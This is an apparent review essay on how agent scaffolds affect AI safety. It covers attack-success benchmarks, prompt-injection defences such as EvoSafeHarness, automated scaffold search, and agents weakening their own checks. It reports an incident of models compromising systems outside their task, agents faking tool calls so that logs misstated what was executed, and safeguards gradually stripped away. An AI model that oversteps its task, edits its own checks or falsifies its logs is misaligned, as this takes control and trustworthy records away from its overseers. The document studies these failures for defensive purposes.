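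*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing models without a scaffold to the same models in five scaffolds for scientific work. Under an automated attack that adapts its requests to the model's replies, GPT-5.5 complied with 2% of harmful requests without a scaffold and 38% to 60% with one. Other combinations of model and scaffold showed little change or became safer, so a model's score without a scaffold can overstate or understate its safety with one.

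Gringras found smaller differences, but that doesn't contradict this argument. The study gave agents questionnaires inside a scaffold, which changes the internal processing but leaves out most of the other three differences.

As a remedy, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose testing agents in realistic situations where they have a real opportunity to misbehave. Developers could check whether such a test catches misbehavior by running it on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The benchmark *HarnessRisk* (2026) is a step toward this. It runs 128 multi-turn cases in fresh sandboxes and reports results for 14 pairs of model and scaffold. GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, scored 92.7% for usefulness, but attacks on it succeeded 75.6% of the time.

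Testing a model and scaffold as a pair also has a limit, because once a company offers the model to outside developers, they can put it into any scaffold they like. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make this point about safety training, which may not carry over to scaffolds that weren't part of the training, but it applies equally to tests before release.

### Scaffolds built to restrict

The scaffolds in Gringras's study organised the model's work and didn't block any harmful actions. Scaffolds designed to restrict agents have had larger benefits. Agent-C, for example, kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 within a shop's policy even when simulated customers pressed it to break the rules.

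OpenAI reports an even larger effect. After the July incident, it built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises computer systems outside its task. The original test had run without many of the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise such systems "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt.

A reduction of this size would matter a great deal, but the result has several limits. The words "can drop" suggest that the reduction wasn't always so large. The comparison changed the scaffold and the system prompt together, so it doesn't show whether code prevented the attacks or the prompt led the model not to try them. The difference matters because a determined attacker can often override a prompt. Gertler and colleagues add that the figure applies to one evaluation and doesn't measure how much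 safer scaffolds make models in general. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave too much risk if many agents are running. If one run in ten compromised an outside system before the reduction, one in a thousand still would afterward, or about ten in 10,000 runs.

A scaffold can also make an agent's work easier to check. Winninger tested this in a small study for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. A small model, Gemma 4 e4b, reviewed a program of about 500 lines that contained 11 planted flaws, such as a function that could return a value outside its permitted range. One version followed strict coding rules, with precise declarations of the data each function accepts and the rules for each module written at the top of that module. The other version had looser declarations and kept the module rules in a separate document. The model worked with or without a simple tool for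 looking up the documentation for any part of the code.

| Version of the program | Flaws found without the tool | Flaws found with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Strict coding rules | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

The strict rules didn't block any of the flaws, because Winninger had chosen flaws that the automatic checks would miss. They helped by making the code easier to review. When the reviewer worked without the tool, it found three additional flaws in the strict version, all of which broke rules that apply across the whole program. In the ordinary version, those rules were in the separate document, which the reviewer wasn't given as it went through the code function by function. So the gain may come mostly from where the rules were written, and a developer could get much of it by moving a few paragraphs of text. When the reviewer had the tool, the strict version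 helped it find only one more flaw.

The strict version also led to some false alarms. Without the tool, 88.9% of the reviewer's warnings were correct, compared with 100% for the ordinary version. Winninger calls the results preliminary and reports that they were reversed with an earlier review prompt. With that prompt, the reviewer found 4 of 8 flaws in the strict version with the tool and 5 of 8 in the ordinary version without it.

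## Scaffolds written or changed by models

People designed most of the scaffolds described so far, but models wrote parts of some of them. AutoHarness generated its own move filters, OpenAI's models wrote rules for AgentSpec and ActPlane, and in SIA, one agent rewrote another's scaffold. Researchers have also built systems that search automatically over whole scaffolds. Letting models rewrite scaffolds is a problem for hard constraints, because an agent that can rewrite its scaffold may also be able to rewrite the checks in it.

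### The search loop

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* describes the basic procedure:

1. A worker agent attempts a task with the current scaffold, and the system records each step.
2. An evaluator agent compares the worker's claims with the actual state of the environment, then writes a diagnosis and a score.
3. The system keeps this version of the scaffold as the best so far if its score is higher than any earlier one.
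4. A third agent reads the history of versions and scores, and edits the best version to produce the next.

The edits can change prompts, tools, the order of steps, what the worker sees and which model it uses. An outer loop then improves the search itself by running it on many tasks and editing the evaluator's instructions, the scoring rule and the number of rounds. The paper reports no experiments.

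Its rule for keeping a version is also weak. The score depends on whether the worker passed the task and, in a tie, on how long it took, so a version that happens to run faster counts as an improvement. Using more test tasks reduces such chance gains but doesn't remove them. Suppose the agent solves half of all tasks, and ten edits have no effect on that rate. If the system tests each edit on a different 20 tasks, the best of the ten will score about 67% on average.

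Other edits raise the score only on the tasks used in the search. For instance, a rule might name a file that appears in one of those tasks. The usual safeguard is to hold back some tasks until the search has ended. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) enforces this separation by keeping the held-out tasks and the budget controls outside the sandbox where the optimising model works.

### HarnessBank

In *HarnessBank*, Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026) searched for better scaffolds for Qwen3.6-27B, using Claude Opus 4.8 to diagnose failures and write the changes. Opus could change prompts, background knowledge, running code and settings, but not the scoring code. The system filed each successful version by the part it changed and the type of failure it addressed, and kept the best in each category. Opus could then combine fixes for different failures instead of repeatedly editing a single leading version.

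A new version first runs on a sample of the training tasks, where it must pass four gates:

- **Validity:** the test environment worked, so a crashed sandbox doesn't count as a failure by the agent.
- **Activation:** the new part of the scaffold actually ran.
- **Significance:** the improvement is larger than chance would easily explain.
- **Gain:** the new version did better than the one it came from.

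For the significance gate, let δ̄ be the average change in success rate over n tasks and s the standard deviation of the changes. The gate requires

z = δ̄ / (s / √n) ≥ 1.96

An average gain of 10 points over 25 tasks, with a standard deviation of 30 points, gives z ≈ 1.67, which fails the test. An edit with no effect still has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing, so a long search will accept some edits that have no effect.

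After the search, Luo and colleagues tested the version with the best training score on held-out tasks from the same benchmark:

| Benchmark | Original scaffold | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 36.1% | 45.4% |
| LiveCode (programming) | 58.1% | 71.8% |
| Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.3% | 66.0% |
| BrowseComp+ (web research) | 16.9% | 30.8% |
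| GDPval (office work) | 43.7% | 52.9% |
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 41.3% | 56.7% |
| SWE-bench (bug fixing) | 47.4% | 52.6% |

All the gains were statistically significant except the one on SWE-bench, which had only 26 test tasks. Qwen often used up its reasoning budget and returned an empty response. Much of the improvement came from the new scaffolds detecting this and switching off extended reasoning for the next attempt.

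Luo and colleagues removed the significance gate on only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2. The final score stayed the same, but the search stored two useless versions and was still running at its 20-round limit, whereas with the gate it stopped after ten rounds. HarnessBank beat two earlier search methods overall, but the comparison is unfair because HarnessBank used Opus to propose changes, while the earlier methods used Qwen, a much weaker model.

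### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

Other searches have brought no improvement even on new tasks from the same benchmark. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. Average success across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. HarnessBank may have done better because its task model was weaker and had an obvious fault for a stronger model to find.

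A scaffold search also runs the agent many times, and those runs could instead be used to solve the tasks directly. When Wang and colleagues gave each method five attempts per task and let it use the task's tests, plain repetition solved 82.0% of tasks, while five rounds of scaffold search solved 79.0% at least once. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) similarly found that overfitting or extra computation explained a large share of the gains in many settings.

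Searching for a better scaffold helped in games with unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold, 59.3 when it could revise its stored notes, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and other parts of the scaffold. The model adapted its scaffold to one game at a time, so the result shows that an agent can adapt during a task, but not that its scaffold will work elsewhere.

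*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of transfer to other benchmarks. The researchers ran agents three times on each of 100 coding tasks and had a model compare successful and failed runs of the same task. From each comparison, the model could write an intervention consisting of a trigger and guidance. In one case, after an agent's tests had passed, the scaffold prompted it to check whether the tests covered every requirement, and the agent found and fixed a bug.

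The system replayed each intervention on recordings from other tasks. It discarded those that would trigger almost everywhere, or more often in successful runs than in failed ones. A model also rejected guidance that depended on the solution to the original task.

Xia and colleagues then froze the scaffolds and tested them on two other benchmarks. Scores rose by 1.1 to 7.9 points in all 12 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 89.9% to 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from −1.1 to 12.4 points. The consistent gains across combinations are therefore better evidence than any single result, even though the combinations share tasks.

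Improving a strong agent is difficult because there are few failures to fix and many successes to spoil. If the original scaffold solves a share p₀ of the tasks, and the new one rescues a fraction r of the failures but spoils a fraction q of the successes, the success rate changes by

Δ = (1 − p₀)r − p₀q

At a baseline success rate of p₀ = 0.9, spoiling 1% of the successes cancels the benefit of rescuing 9% of the failures. Meta-Harness, an earlier search method, gained 2.0 points on the search tasks in this study but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE, one of the two new benchmarks. It rescued about as many DeepSWE runs as TransHarness but spoiled far more. A version of TransHarness that prescribed a correction, instead of advising the agent to re-examine the problem, scored 65.5% on DeepSWE, compared with 76.4% for the standard version and 73.2% for the original scaffold.

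It is less clear whether new scaffolds let a model solve tasks it could never solve before. Luo and colleagues infer that they do from higher success within three attempts, but three attempts are too few to show that a model could never solve a task. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tested an optimised text-classification scaffold on new datasets. The optimised scaffold did slightly better than the original on two of the datasets when the model had one attempt per task, but worse on all of them when it had 64.

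### EvoSafeHarness

Most searches optimize only for task success. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for scaffolds that make a particular model safe in a particular domain. Each candidate has a written policy, which the models in the scaffold read, and a program that runs the checks and allows, rewrites or blocks each tool call. A policy alone would be a soft constraint, and a program with fixed rules might be unable to judge, for example, whether an action serves the user's request.

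Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The Designer, by default Claude Opus 4.8, writes a policy and a program based on a description of the domain and the failures of earlier candidates. The first round starts from principles taken from existing defences, including CaMeL.
2. The Criticizer, a separate model call, looks for cheap ways around each rule, such as renaming a file or rephrasing an instruction. It can't see the test tasks or the Designer's reasoning. If a rule depends on such details without good reason, the Designer has to revise it.
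3. The candidate goes through a code check, a few tasks, a larger sample and finally the full set of search tasks. The system stops candidates early if they fail the basic checks or are clearly worse than no defence.
4. The Analyzer sorts the failures by type of attack and cause, and passes its conclusions to the Designer.

A candidate's score is the share of harmless tasks completed minus the share of attacks that succeed, so a scaffold that refuses everything scores zero.

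Li and colleagues tested the method on DecodingTrust-Agent, a benchmark of direct attacks, in which the user asks for something harmful, and indirect attacks, in which data contains hidden harmful instructions. They ran a separate search for each of the 15 combinations of five models and three domains (files, finance and telecoms), then tested each scaffold on 100 held-out tasks. The table shows the averages. Progent is a defence that writes a set of minimal permissions for each request.

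| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 50.9% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 69.7% | 44.3% | 31.1% |
| Progent | 56.4% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8% | 12.6% | 7.4% |

EvoSafeHarness stopped about as many attacks as Progent but reduced usefulness by 3.3 points, compared with 26.7 for Progent. The comparison with CaMeL is less informative because CaMeL assumes a trustworthy user, wasn't designed to stop direct attacks, and had to be adapted to the benchmark. On AgentDojo, which tests the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop, both systems stopped every attack, but agents completed 82.8% of tasks with EvoSafeHarness and 41.0% with CaMeL.

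Some serious failures are not visible in the averages. Direct attacks on DeepSeek V4-Flash in the file domain still succeeded 74.3% of the time, down from 94.3%. Scam messages to financial clients succeeded in 9 of 15 cases with or without the new scaffolds. Sending a message to the client was a permitted action, and the search found no check that could separate harmful messages from legitimate ones.

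Li and colleagues tested the Criticizer by repeating three searches without it. The resulting scaffolds scored as well or better on the tasks used in the search, but 9 to 31 points worse on held-out tasks. One rule in the telecoms scaffold protected personal data only in calls to two tools, `query_customer` and `query_account`, so it would not have covered a similar tool with another name. Such rules explain only part of the difference, because the finance scaffold had none and still scored 19 points worse. Each result comes from a single search.

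### Why one scaffold does not suit every model

In one attack on the file domain, hidden text instructs the agent to copy a file into a concealed folder as a "backup". Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely complies. Its scaffold therefore includes a reminder that tool results are untrusted, and uses a second copy of Sonnet to check whether the action is harmful and whether it serves the task. GLM-5 complies more often, and a second copy of GLM-5 would tend to make the same mistakes, so its scaffold adds code that blocks access to hidden locations and secret files whatever the model decides.

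All 15 scaffolds checked the agent's actions, but only two, both for Sonnet, also had a model scan incoming text for malicious instructions. In one finance task, hidden text changed an order to buy 45 shares into a sale. Qwen3.7-plus's scaffold never identified the text, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked for a purchase.

Strict checks can also reduce a strong model's usefulness more than they improve its security. Without a defence, 1.9% of direct and 7.6% of indirect attacks on Sonnet succeeded, so Progent had few successful attacks left to prevent. Yet it reduced the share of harmless tasks Sonnet completed from 84.5% to 56.7%.

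Luo and colleagues tested more directly whether different models need different scaffolds by applying changes made for one model to another. On Omni-MATH, the fix for excessive reasoning added 11.7 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 11.0 for a larger Qwen model with the same fault. For Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned too little, the fix lowered the score by 1.5 points, while a change that increased reasoning raised it by 15.3. Adding that change to the larger Qwen model's improved scaffold lowered that model's score by 15.7 points. A developer who switches models therefore needs to test the scaffold again.

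### When an agent can change its own checks

Scaffold code prevents an action a by ensuring that the map f, defined earlier, turns no output into a. This guarantee holds only while f stays the same. If the agent can produce an output that replaces f with a version that permits a, it can take the forbidden action in two steps, each with a probability above zero. For example, a coding agent that can edit the file containing its commit check can delete the check and then commit untested code.

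The loss of control can also be gradual. Gertler and colleagues use the term "progressive envelope degradation" for a series of changes that together weaken the checks on an agent and expand what it may do, although no single change shows the full loss of control. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one can easily miss this, so comparing the current scaffold with the original is also important.

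*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measured a similar process with written safeguards. The agent's scaffold had four overlapping safeguards against using another person's login details. In each round, the system proposed deleting one safeguard and kept the deletion if the agent then solved more of a batch of tasks. Deleting one caused almost no visible harm while another still worked, so the tests did not show that protection was weakening. Five of six runs ended with inadequate protection.

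Testing for harm as well didn't solve the problem. In one run, the system checked every risky task in each batch and still accepted three deletions. With the final scaffold, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash misused login details in 2.5% of runs, while the weaker Qwen3-30B, which relied on a safeguard that had been removed, did so in 57.5%.

A significance test blocked most deletions that would have passed by luck. It did not block deletions that really helped the agent finish its tasks, and larger samples made those deletions easier to accept. In one setting, all six runs stayed protected with batches of 20 tasks, and all six lost protection with batches of 40. Because So and colleagues planted most of the deletions, these rates don't show how often runs lose protection in practice.

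Their finding also casts doubt on one of EvoSafeHarness's simplifications. The search removed a general safety policy from one telecoms scaffold because it lowered usefulness by 10 points and stopped no attack that the other checks missed. Li and colleagues present this as an improvement, but the policy might have been a useful backup if another check had failed.

### Keeping limits out of the agent's reach

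The most direct remedy is to fix the essential rules before the run and store them where the agent can't edit them. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can edit much of its scaffold, but the system rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte. It also holds changes for review if their gains are suspiciously large. A protected test can still be flawed, and two of the system's private tests had flaws that remained exploitable for a full iteration.

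Developers need to protect the tests, the logs and the choice of model, as well as the list of permissions. *Ouroboros* (2026) treats a change of model as an audited configuration change, because a different model might refuse fewer harmful requests.

Freezing the wording of a soft constraint is less reliable than freezing code. When So and colleagues froze the safety text, all four runs kept it and caused no harm with the original model. But one agent added a tip elsewhere in its prompt against "extra profile/account checks", which worked against the frozen rules. They also tried removing each remaining safeguard in turn and rejecting the new version if any removal left the agent unprotected. None of the six runs with this test ended unprotected.

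An agent can also add rules safely if they can only tighten its limits. Let A₀ be the set of actions allowed at the start, and A₁ to Aₙ the sets allowed by later rules. The agent may then take only actions in

A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

No new rule can enlarge the set of permitted actions. ActPlane works this way, and *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) applies the same principle to a chain of checks, where a later check can block an action but can't reverse an earlier block. However, an agent can't remove a mistaken rule it has added, so false blocks may accumulate. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) instead proposes letting the agent's authority rise and fall below a fixed ceiling.

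*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that an agent never gain authority by creating a new capability. An agent that writes a tool for publishing software should still need permission to publish.

Gertler and colleagues propose recording the scaffold at the start and end of each run, along with every important permitted change in between. The entry for each change would show the old and new values and who requested and authorised the change. The scaffold would write all of these entries to a log that the agent can't edit.

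Such a log can still be wrong. Gertler and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 OpenAI incident, in which agents shared ways to fake tool calls so that the recorded commands differed from those executed. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained fakes, all small in scale. Gertler and colleagues therefore recommend recording changes where they take effect and comparing the log with independent observations of the scaffold. A developer can use a good record to restore an earlier scaffold, but this doesn't undo actions the agent took while a check was switched off, such as sending an email.
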